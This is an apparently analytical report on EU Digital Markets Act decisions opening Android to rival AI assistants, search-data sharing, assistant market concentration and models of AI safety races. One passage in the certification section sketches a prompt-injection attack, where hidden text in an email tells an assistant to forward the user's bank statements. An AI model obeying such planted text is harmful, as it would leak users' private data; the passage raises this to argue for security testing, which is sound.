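The Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta because none of the duties in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) fitted the case. Steptoe notes that the act's messaging rule requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services but does not cover assistants. Android is easier to bring under the DMA because Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use.

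On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two "specification" decisions to Google, announced in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A specification decision is binding and tells a gatekeeper how to meet an existing duty. It does not find that the company broke the law and cannot impose a fine. If Google ignored either decision, the Commission would have to open a separate case.

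A phone assistant works in stages, and a rival needs access at each one. Suppose a user's partner messages to ask when the user's flight lands. An assistant with full access can see the message on the screen, find the flight number in the email app, offer a reply, and send it if the user agrees. If the assistant lacks that access, the user has to open its app and type the question. The table lists the 11 features that Google must open, as described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on AI services. The last column shows which ones Google may reserve for certified assistants.

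| Stage | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button | Open on top of the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Invocation | Wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the display is off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone | Search the data of many apps in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware suggestions | Offer help unasked, using the screen or the user's location | Yes |
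| Context | Live sensor data | Use the microphone, camera and screen as Google does | No |
| Actions | Functions inside apps | Send a message, write a note or schedule a meeting in another app | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app in a background window, for example to order groceries | Yes |
| Actions | System settings | Change the brightness, control music or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
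| Resources | Google's on-device models | Call the small Gemini models on the phone with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Other on-device models | Run its own models on the phone's hardware on equal terms | No |
| Resources | Background running | Finish a task while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, so in the first year people who use two assistants may have to choose which one responds to its wake word. The duties apply to Android phones from every manufacturer. When Google adds functions to one of the 11 features, it must make them available to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

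Rival assistants will also be able to act in Google's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone apps through the operating system, if the user agrees. This will give them much, but not all, of the personal context that Gemini has on a phone. The shared store of app data contains only what each app keeps on the phone and its developer has chosen to share with other assistants. Personal Intelligence also uses records on Google's servers, including Photos and the user's search history, but Article 6(7) covers the operating system rather than the user's account. A different DMA duty lets users authorise another company to receive a continuous copy of their data from designated services, which include Search and YouTube but not Photos or Gmail.

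Phone makers can still install an assistant of their choice and sell the default position, but Google can't limit the features to the default assistant. This corrects a design described by Scott Morton, in which Android gave only the default assistant access to the central store of app data. A phone could have only one default, so anyone who wanted to try ChatGPT as a full assistant had to demote Gemini first. After the change, people could compare the two on the same phone, which is similar to the trials that changed minds about Bing in the search experiments. People who never change their settings will still have the assistant that came with the phone.

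### The case for acting early

Scott Morton makes the strongest case for the Android rules. Most people have one phone, so its operating system determines which assistants can reach them and how well those assistants work. Scott Morton calls the current restrictions "substantial foreclosure" even though people can install a rival's ordinary app, because an app that can't see the screen or act for its user is a poor substitute for one that can. Google could also gain the kind of feedback loop it had in search, and the market could tip before a court had heard any evidence, a delay that a duty already in force avoids.

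Scott Morton adds that the rules will draw AI investment to Europe because new companies there will know they can reach phone users. European companies receive 6% of worldwide funding for AI start-ups, and American companies receive 61%. Her argument about investment is weaker than the rest, because a developer in San Francisco can use the new features to sell to Europeans without moving to Europe. Ribera said half the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies. The rules may give Europeans better choices without changing where companies build the assistants.

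The paper discussed the Commission's April draft, which set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of the features. The final decision gave Google seven more months. Scott Morton's worry about speed therefore also applies to the remedy, because Google can keep improving Gemini on Android, and collecting feedback on it, until August 2027.

### Google's objections and the certification of rivals

When the Commission opened the proceedings in January 2026, Google replied that Android was already open, that it already licensed search data to competitors, and that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The security concern has a technical basis. An email from a stranger could contain hidden text telling the assistant that reads it to forward the user's bank statements, and an assistant with permission to act in other apps might do it. Gemini faces the same attack, so this is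 a reason to test every assistant. Opening the features to many developers does make the security of the weakest assistant more important, because Google can fix Gemini itself but has to rely on other developers to fix theirs.

In response, the Commission requires user consent for each assistant's access to a feature and lets Google restrict five of the features to certified assistants. The five cover app data, context-aware suggestions and all three kinds of action. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment must take no more than four weeks. The criteria must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Independent organisations will certify assistants alongside Google.

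Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this lets Google judge its own competitors on the features they need most. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some of the criteria are hard to test, such as whether an assistant has been "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can also suspend a certified assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm, but the decision doesn't say how strong the evidence must be. Google's existing system for disabling harmful Android apps has sometimes flagged harmless ones.

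According to the commentary, the decision is also inconsistent with the Commission's March 2025 decision on opening Apple's iPhone features to devices such as headphones and watches. The Commission held then that a gatekeeper could not decide which companies benefit, and could not refuse them simply because it did not trust them. An assistant that can read messages and spend money is riskier than a pair of headphones, which may explain the change.

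The public will also see less of how Google is supervised than under the April draft. The draft required Google to publish regular progress reports, but the decision requires public versions only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. In several places, the decision requires Google to achieve a result where the draft required it to provide a particular API. An outside developer can test an API and complain if it fails, but checking whether a rival's assistant works "as well as" Gemini takes experiments that a regulator may not have the staff to run.

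Scott Morton accepts that Google may set conditions so that only responsible developers get access, so the dispute with the Wolters Kluwer commentary is over who applies them. Google's record on search data supports the critics, since its first offer left out so much that hardly anyone accepted it. If Google interpreted the certification criteria as narrowly, rejected developers would have to appeal to a body Google chose or wait for the Commission, which would bring back the delay the DMA was supposed to avoid. Certification would also be easier for OpenAI than for a start-up with ten engineers, even if Google applied the rules fairly. An independent body could have run the same tests without Google's conflict of interest.

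### Search data for chatbots

The second decision, on search data, rests on Article 6(11) of the DMA. Google's earlier offer to share this data with other search engines excluded chatbots. The Commission decided that an AI chatbot with a search function counts as a search engine, so that Google's advantage in search would not extend to its chatbots.

According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data, a recipient must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have run a search service there for two years, or be a company less than two years old with more than €50 million of investment. Independent auditors check each recipient's security before it gets the data, again within six months, and then every year. Google can refuse companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by countries that pose a serious cybersecurity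 risk.

To anonymise the data, Google first removes names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can tell which queries came from the same person. It then deletes very long queries and those containing rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords. Finally, it makes details such as location less precise until each user shares their location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others. For 95% of users, that group will have at least 29,000 people. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records and must not try to identify anyone.

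The deletions reduce the value of the data, but perhaps less than expected. Small search engines gain the most from rare queries, as the Cliqz experiment showed, and many rare queries consist of common words. "Pasadena Ethiopian restaurant" contains no unusual term, so it might be kept, while a search for a little-known person would be deleted. Recipients get no search histories, so the data won't help them learn about individuals. The data also arrives at least seven days late, so it is a poor guide to breaking news, one of the subjects chatbots most need web search for.

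Google had to complete the dataset by November 2026 and must set its prices by January 2027, when sharing begins. It can charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital used. Google may ask for an extra margin from very large recipients, which could eventually include OpenAI. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, which is meant to give it time to build its own technology. The estimates for Bing suggest that sharing data moves few users by itself, so it may mainly help smaller search engines and chatbots that already have users but have poor search results.

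### Consent to combining personal data

While the Android decision gives rivals more personal context, Article 5(2) of the DMA limits how freely a gatekeeper can use its own. A gatekeeper needs people's consent to combine data from a core platform service that the Commission has designated with other data, to use data from such a service in another service that it provides separately, or to sign people in to other services in order to combine their data. People who refuse must get an equivalent, less personalised service, and the gatekeeper can't repeat the same request within a year.

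Google's designated services include Search, Maps, YouTube, Android and Chrome, but not Gmail, Photos or Gemini. Google therefore needs consent under the DMA's rule on combining data before it uses someone's YouTube history in Gemini. The rule does not obviously cover Gemini's use of a Gmail inbox, since neither service is on the list. Yet most of the emails, bookings and receipts that make an assistant useful come from Gmail. The EU's general privacy law still applies, and Google's 2023 commitments to the German competition authority include Gmail.

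If Google launched Personal Intelligence in the EEA and still required Gemini app users to leave Keep Activity on, a regulator could doubt whether they had freely consented to the training as well as to the personalisation.

The Commission enforced the rule in advertising in April 2025, when it fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between letting the company combine their data for personalised advertisements and paying a subscription. When Meta began using conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements in December 2025, it left out the EU. Independent developers face no equivalent duty under the DMA, because the Commission has not designated their assistants as core platform services. The rule therefore slows platform owners but not these competitors, although everyone has to obey the privacy law.

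### Apple's use of Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini. According to press reports collected by Scott Morton, Apple will get a custom version with about a trillion parameters and pay Google around $1 billion a year, and perhaps $5 billion over the life of the agreement. Google pays Apple far more than that to be the default search engine on Apple's devices and could return the AI fee by raising the search payment, so it is hard to tell which company is in effect paying the other for the Gemini deal.

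Like the search contracts, the agreement puts Google's technology on the iPhone, and Scott Morton fears that rivals could then be shut out of both Android and the iPhone. But Apple says that it will discard personal data after using the model to answer a question. If so, Google gets revenue from the iPhone without the feedback that came with default search, and the deal does little to strengthen a data network effect. ChatGPT also remains available through Apple's software. The contract's terms are not public, so Scott Morton wants a competition authority to examine them. The American search judgment restricts exclusive deals for the Gemini app, but Apple is licensing a model to run inside its own product.

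Apple has the same duty under the DMA as Google. If the new Siri can read a user's messages and act in other apps, Apple must let rival assistants on the iPhone do the same, whichever company's model Siri runs on. In June 2026 Apple said it would delay the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the DMA. The Commission rejected Apple's accusations the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

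Scott Morton expects Apple to give way eventually because it won't want to lose European customers to Android phones with a wide choice of capable assistants. But those phones won't exist until Google complies with its own order in 2027, so Apple can wait. The rules leave Europeans without the new Siri or Google's Personal Intelligence until then, in return for competition that may come later.

### Publishers, YouTube and Copilot

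In December 2025 the Commission also opened an investigation into whether Google uses the work of web publishers and YouTube creators for AI on unfair terms. Publishers complain that they cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its search results, which they need for visitors. YouTube creators have to let Google use their videos for purposes that include training AI, while YouTube's rules prohibit other developers from training on them.

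This case best fits the idea that a platform owner has data its rivals cannot get. Other developers can read a public web page unless its publisher blocks them, whereas a publisher that blocks Google loses its place in search. Google also owns the largest collection of videos and can itself refuse other developers access to it. The Commission would still have to show that the videos make a model noticeably better than the alternatives do. It has no deadline for finishing an antitrust investigation.

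The clearest case about Microsoft's Copilot concerns consumer protection. Microsoft added the assistant to its personal Office subscriptions in Australia and raised the price of the cheaper one from A$109 to A$159 a year. In October 2025 Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued the company, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers. According to the regulator, Microsoft told them to accept the higher price or cancel, and only those who started to cancel learned that they could keep their old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to those who switched back.

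Microsoft's bundling of Copilot with Office is unusual because customers could have refused the assistant if they had known how. In the economic models, a company lowers the price of a package to get people to accept a product they didn't choose. Microsoft raised the price and depended on customers not looking for the alternative. Customers who pay for an assistant this way may not use it, so Microsoft gets revenue at once but gets feedback only if they use it. The commitments on Teams that Microsoft gave the European Commission in 2025 do not require it to sell Office without Copilot.

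## Market shares, switching and the use of several assistants

European regulators intervened early because they feared that the market for assistants would tip towards companies that own phones, search engines and messaging apps. By late 2026 that had not happened. OpenAI, which has no older consumer product, still had the most popular assistant, though Google had closed much of the gap in users.

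### What user counts measure

ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and 100 million weekly users by that November, according to *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj). By early November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of the consumer product. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion users in October 2026, up 350 million from a year earlier.

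Google counts Gemini's users by the month, while OpenAI counts ChatGPT's by the week. Someone who opens an assistant once in October counts as a monthly user for October but as a weekly user in only one of its weeks. ChatGPT's real lead is therefore larger than 200 million users.

Companies also differ in which products they include in their user counts. In July 2026 the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users and AI Mode in Google Search had more than a billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count those people twice.

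The table gives figures for six assistants. Claude's come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use. The developers of the other five published their own.

| Assistant | Earlier figure | Later figure | What the later figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100 million weekly, November 2023 | 1.2 billion weekly, November 2026 | ChatGPT itself |
| Gemini | 650 million monthly, autumn 2025 | 1 billion monthly, October 2026 | The Gemini app, without AI Mode |
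| Meta AI | 700 million monthly, January 2025 | 1 billion monthly, May 2025 | Mostly use inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger |
| Copilot | 100 million monthly, July 2025 | 150 million monthly, October 2025 | Microsoft's own Copilots, for consumers and businesses |
| Claude | About 44 million monthly, May 2025 | 245 million monthly, May 2026 | App and website |
| Grok | – | About 600 million monthly, January 2026 | X and Grok together |

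Outside estimates can be much lower than the companies' own figures. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), although Google had announced 750 million in February. Tech Digest reported that Sensor Tower gave Meta AI less than 5% of the market, although Meta had claimed a billion users a year earlier. This is probably because most people come across Meta AI in WhatsApp or Instagram, and few open its own app.

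### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%. The squares of these shares add up to 3,026. The other assistants shared the remaining 15.6%, each with less than 5%, so their squares add at most 75 to that total.

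Comparable earlier figures are harder to find. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) reports that in April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors and Bard, as Gemini was then called, had 19.5 million. The table compares only these two assistants at both dates, then gives the index for wider groups.

| Date | Measure | Assistants included | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Visitors | ChatGPT and Bard | 8,420 |
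| May 2026 | Monthly users | ChatGPT and Gemini | 5,310 |
| May 2026 | Monthly users | All in Sensor Tower's estimates | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| September 2026 | Sessions | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek | 6,630 to 6,740 |

Concentration between ChatGPT and Google's assistant fell a lot in three years. The starting point exaggerates the fall, because in April 2023 Google offered Bard only in the United States and the United Kingdom, through a waiting list.

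The last row comes from the research firm Graphite, which estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions on six chatbots in September 2026 and that no rival had 10% (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). The market looks like three companies of equal size when measured by users, but more like one company with 80% and another with 20% when measured by sessions. Graphite left out Meta AI and Copilot, but adding them would not close a gap that large.

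Most of the difference comes from how much each person uses an assistant. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026*, a Sensor Tower post, that ChatGPT's users spent about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 100 for Gemini's and 120 for Claude's. Multiplying these figures by each assistant's number of users gives ChatGPT about 71% of the three assistants' combined time, Gemini 20% and Claude 9%.

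Session counts are more relevant to the data network effect than user counts, because each session can produce feedback. If this effect were strong, it would by now favour OpenAI over Google. Time spent is a better guide to switching costs, since someone who has used an assistant for hours has given it more information than someone who opened it once.

### Leaving an assistant or adding another

Sensor Tower (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. This share can fall without anyone leaving ChatGPT. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, which suggests that Sensor Tower adds up the audiences of all assistants and counts a person who uses two of them twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 60 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 62.5% (100 of 160).

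ChatGPT kept growing. Its mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, two months after its share dropped below half. Its sessions had been flat for a year but began rising again in July, and it added 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November. Gemini's growth has slowed. It added 100 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025 and 50 million in the third quarter of 2026.

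The clearest case of consumers leaving an assistant was a response to a military deal rather than to product quality. In the week of 9 to 15 March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate. Many appeared to move to Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT then regained the lead by a smaller margin than before. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

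People can therefore change assistants quickly when they have a reason to. But the episode is a poor test of platform lock-in, because neither company owns a platform, and a person who deletes an app can keep the account and continue using the website. It also did little visible damage to ChatGPT's total.

Huang attributes Gemini's gains in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea to its place in Android and Google's other services. This is an analyst's interpretation, not a test, but the European gains help separate the effect of distribution from that of data. Google had not offered Personal Intelligence in the European Economic Area, so personal context of that kind cannot explain Gemini's growth there. Better models or Gemini's placement on Android phones could explain it.

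There is little direct evidence on how many consumers use several assistants. Most pay nothing, so a second assistant is cheap to try. More than 100 million people, roughly one in twelve weekly users, paid for ChatGPT by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. They have more reason to stick to one assistant because, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a flat monthly fee discourages people from signing up for two.

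People also seem to keep using search engines after they start using assistants. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Yet Google's search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and Pichai said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)).

### Business customers

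Businesses buy AI either as subscriptions for their staff or through an API, which lets their software call a model and is billed by the token. Changing which model the software calls can be as simple as editing one line of code, though a team then has to test the new model and often rewrite the prompts.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language model APIs fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. In coding, it estimates that Anthropic had 54% in 2025 and OpenAI had 21%. The squares of the three companies' overall shares add up to about 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Concentration by this measure barely changed even though the lead passed to another company, so a high concentration index is weak evidence of entrenchment.

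In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Market shares can still move quickly because spending grows so fast that new projects soon outweigh old ones. When growth slows, this low rate of switching would protect whichever company is ahead.

Many organisations also use several suppliers at once. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of business leaders in which 80.4% of organisations using generative AI used more than one underlying model, and 38.4% used four or more. The share using more than one ranged from 91% in technology to 69% in manufacturing. By comparison, 47% used more than one cloud computing provider.

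These figures probably overstate how easily an organisation could switch. Only 0.5% of the people on a Harvard institute's mailing list responded, and those who did were presumably keener on AI than most. An organisation can also use four models while each employee uses only one, for example if its engineers have Claude and its sales team has Copilot. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, and the fourth later joined an Anthropic advisory council.

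The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The brief defines an "AI Economic Frontier" as the best performance available at each price. The number of developers on it rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

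### Capability and ownership

Anthropic and OpenAI have no older consumer products to supply data, but they made the top-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. If exclusive data made models better, the companies with the most of it should have had the best models.

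The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Google is not far behind either. Its Gemini 4 Carbon led a different index in October, according to Rijo, and traffic on Google's API had grown 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

The ranking is good evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without a platform's data, most likely because public text, paid experts and simulated tasks are adequate substitutes for it in training. It is much weaker evidence about consumer lock-in. Benchmarks use the same questions for everyone, so they don't measure whether an assistant can find a particular user's hotel booking. Someone who mostly asks for recipes may also notice no difference between the best model and one from six months ago.

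Claude had about 10% of users in May 2026, although Anthropic's models were among the best. Inertia may have protected ChatGPT and Gemini, or most people may have found all three assistants good enough. Telling these explanations apart would require one developer's assistant to be clearly better at everyday tasks for a year or two. If its share still didn't rise, the leaders would be entrenched. So far no lead has lasted that long.

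### What makes leaving easier

Connectors reduce Google's advantage in access to users' personal information. When a user connects ChatGPT or Claude to Gmail, Google lets the assistant search the mailbox, so the assistant's developer doesn't need to have collected years of email itself. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, gives these connections a common format, so a company can build one connector that works with any assistant that supports the protocol.

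Connectors can reach only the data that the company holding it makes available. Google requires outside companies that store data from people's Gmail accounts to pass a regular security assessment, and a Gmail connector does not give access to someone's search history or to what Google has inferred from their photos. Europe's access orders will make more of this data available on phones, but not everywhere and not until 2027.

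Amazon restricts outside assistants' access to its data and promotes its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Huang reports that Walmart and Target, which have integrated with outside assistants, get more than 1.5% of their traffic from them, while Amazon gets less. Rufus users are nearly twice as likely to buy something as other visitors, though this must be partly because people who ask about a product already want one.

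Importing chat history can directly lower switching costs. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, Gemini accepts chats from other services, and a Claude user can ask the old assistant to write out what it remembers and then paste the answer into Claude. A partial transfer may be enough to offset the loss from switching. In the earlier example, someone who switched after a year with one assistant would gain 8 points but at first lose 16. If an import gave the new assistant as much as it would learn in two months, it would make up the 8-point difference, and the user would lose nothing by switching.

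An imported summary of preferences, though, does not include routines the user has set up, files in the old service or permissions granted to other apps. These will matter more as assistants do more tasks for their users.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what an incumbent can charge. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Meta's Llama model leaked online in March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access, and outsiders quickly began to build on it. Businesses benefit most, since they can move such a model from one host to another. Consumers already get assistants for free, so cheap models give them less reason to switch. But DeepSeek, which develops open-weight models and has no older consumer product, ranked among the top three assistant apps by time spent in early 2026, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. The three accounted for nearly 90% of the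 total.

### Three predictions tested

Manne and Auer argued in 2024, as the Mercatus paper did later, that the success of ChatGPT undermined the theory of data advantages. Meta arguably had the largest collection of real chats, yet a company that few people had heard of took the lead. Manne and Auer concluded that engineering probably mattered more than data.

Their market figures are now badly out of date. They wrote that the entry of Google and Meta had had little effect on ChatGPT's position, when ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Bard. By May 2026 it had 1.7 times as many users as Gemini. Google's gains may have come from distribution and better models, so they do not refute the argument about data. Meta is a better test, since it had both the chats and the apps. By Sensor Tower's count, its assistant still has less than 5% of the market. Their argument is weaker for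 personal context, which Google had barely begun to use when they wrote.

Korinek and Vipra expected competition to be fierce at first and to weaken later. In November 2024 they found the best models almost interchangeable. On a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is the difference between their scores. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so voters would have preferred it about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

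Korinek and Vipra warned that in many digital markets, such rivalry lasted for years until losses grew too large and only one or a few companies survived. They identified several forces that could have the same effect in AI. The cost of training a leading model is rising quickly, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Users tend to stay with the product they already use. User data improves models, though they did not consider it the main source of better quality. A company with the best model can also use it to speed up its own research and build its next model sooner.

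The forecast of fewer developers has not come true so far, since the OECD found more companies at the frontier in 2026 than in 2023. ChatGPT's large lead in sessions is consistent with inertia. OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, 39% through its own products and 30% through Microsoft's. By Menlo's different measure, OpenAI's position among businesses has since weakened considerably. A shake-out could still come later, probably starting when investors stop covering losses. If faster AI research turned out to be the decisive force, it would favour the developer with the best model, which need not be a platform owner.

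Azoulay and colleagues expected established companies to win because they own "complementary assets", the things a company needs to make money from an invention. They argued that newcomers would need these assets even though patents and secrecy would not keep them out for long. They listed six: computing power, the means to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data and data network effects. They also noted that the owners of browsers and messaging apps could make their own model the default and improve its answers with a user's location or browsing history. They expected startups to be limited to building applications on the established companies' models.

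Azoulay and colleagues were right about concentration among consumers, since three companies had 84% of users in May 2026, but two of the three are newcomers that build their own models. Those newcomers rely on the tech giants for some of the assets on the list. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Azoulay and colleagues also allowed for a market with a few leaders, some of them new, which fits the figures better.

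Their hope for an open market depended on Meta continuing to give its models away to weaken its rivals. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so competition from such models depends less on Meta's strategy.

In its assessment, the OECD describes leadership in language models as currently "highly contested" but expects the risks to competition to grow. The risks it lists for consumer and business applications are default settings, exclusive distribution, bundling with existing products and growing switching costs. It adds that open-source software can also lead to new bundles that favour a few companies, and that rising security risks may push customers towards large companies that sell AI and protection together.

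The OECD acknowledges that data on market shares is hard to obtain. Its evidence of competition concerns the price and quality of models, which matter most to businesses that pay by the token and can compare suppliers. Falling token prices do little for people who use free assistants, who are also the most likely to keep whichever assistant came with their phone. Strong competition for business customers can therefore exist alongside growing lock-in among consumers. The OECD advises governments to promote interoperability and to examine partnerships and acquisitions that could shut out rivals. It warns that acting early may hold back innovation, while acting late may leave concentration too entrenched to undo.

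## Effects on safety and oversight

If a few companies end up with most of the consumer market for assistants, they might take fewer risks, since developers who fear losing a race may cut corners on safety. A government could also inspect three companies more easily than thirty. But a company whose users find it hard to leave has less to lose from a careless release. Its model's faults would reach more people, and its managers would have more influence over the officials who supervise it.

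### Why more developers might take less care

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which sets how fast it could build the AI without precautions. It also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

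If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is how much the teams mind a rival winning. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that the leader is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival, and that e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win by choosing just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival would race. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.4, because racing and losing are then both worth 0.2 to the rival, but this makes the chance of disaster 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

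Each extra team makes it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which is a problem for regulators who want developers to publish more.

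In this version of the model, the danger depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, so entrenchment reduces the danger only if it widens that gap. Having more users does not necessarily widen it, because a platform owner could keep most consumers through defaults and personal context while a rival with few users matched its best model.

### A partial reversal

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that extra developers usually make a race more dangerous, but in one version of the model they slow each other down. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Developers who arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes each later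 stage less dangerous.

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. It equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. A single developer would have a hurdle of just r, or 0.25% a month in Gan's example, the same as an industry that agreed on one pace for everyone.

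The table shows the effect of adding developers. The last column applies Gan's formula for the case where each additional developer adds to the total danger instead of sharing a fixed amount.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if each developer adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
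| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% |

In the last column, the hurdle peaks at three developers. Adding a fourth and fifth makes each company less eager to race, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks while it takes into account the same fraction of the danger from its own research. But total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, because more companies could cause an accident.

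The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan uses 25% instead, an agreed pace for all three developers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Gan does not discuss platforms, but entrenchment could raise or lower κ. If the first company to reach a new level of capability could keep its users for years, arriving early would be worth more and κ would be higher. Doubling κ raises the share of computing power used for research from 50% to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. If the owners of phones and search engines kept their users whichever model was best, arriving early would be worth less and κ would be lower. Halving κ cuts research to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. The evidence on defaults suggests a lower κ, while switching costs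 that build up with use suggest a higher one.

In Gan's model, the number of developers stops mattering if they all publish their capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead. In practice, publishing those findings would not remove an advantage that came from users' emails or search histories, which a company cannot publish.

### When safety helps a company compete

In both models, safety is only a cost. Customers cannot prefer the safer product, so the models cannot show rivals competing to be safer. Many Americans deleted ChatGPT in March 2026 over a military contract, which is some evidence that customers care how developers behave. Entrenchment would weaken the pressure this puts on developers. Someone whose assistant has stored a year of their preferences and runs several of their routines may stay after an incident that would have driven a new user away.

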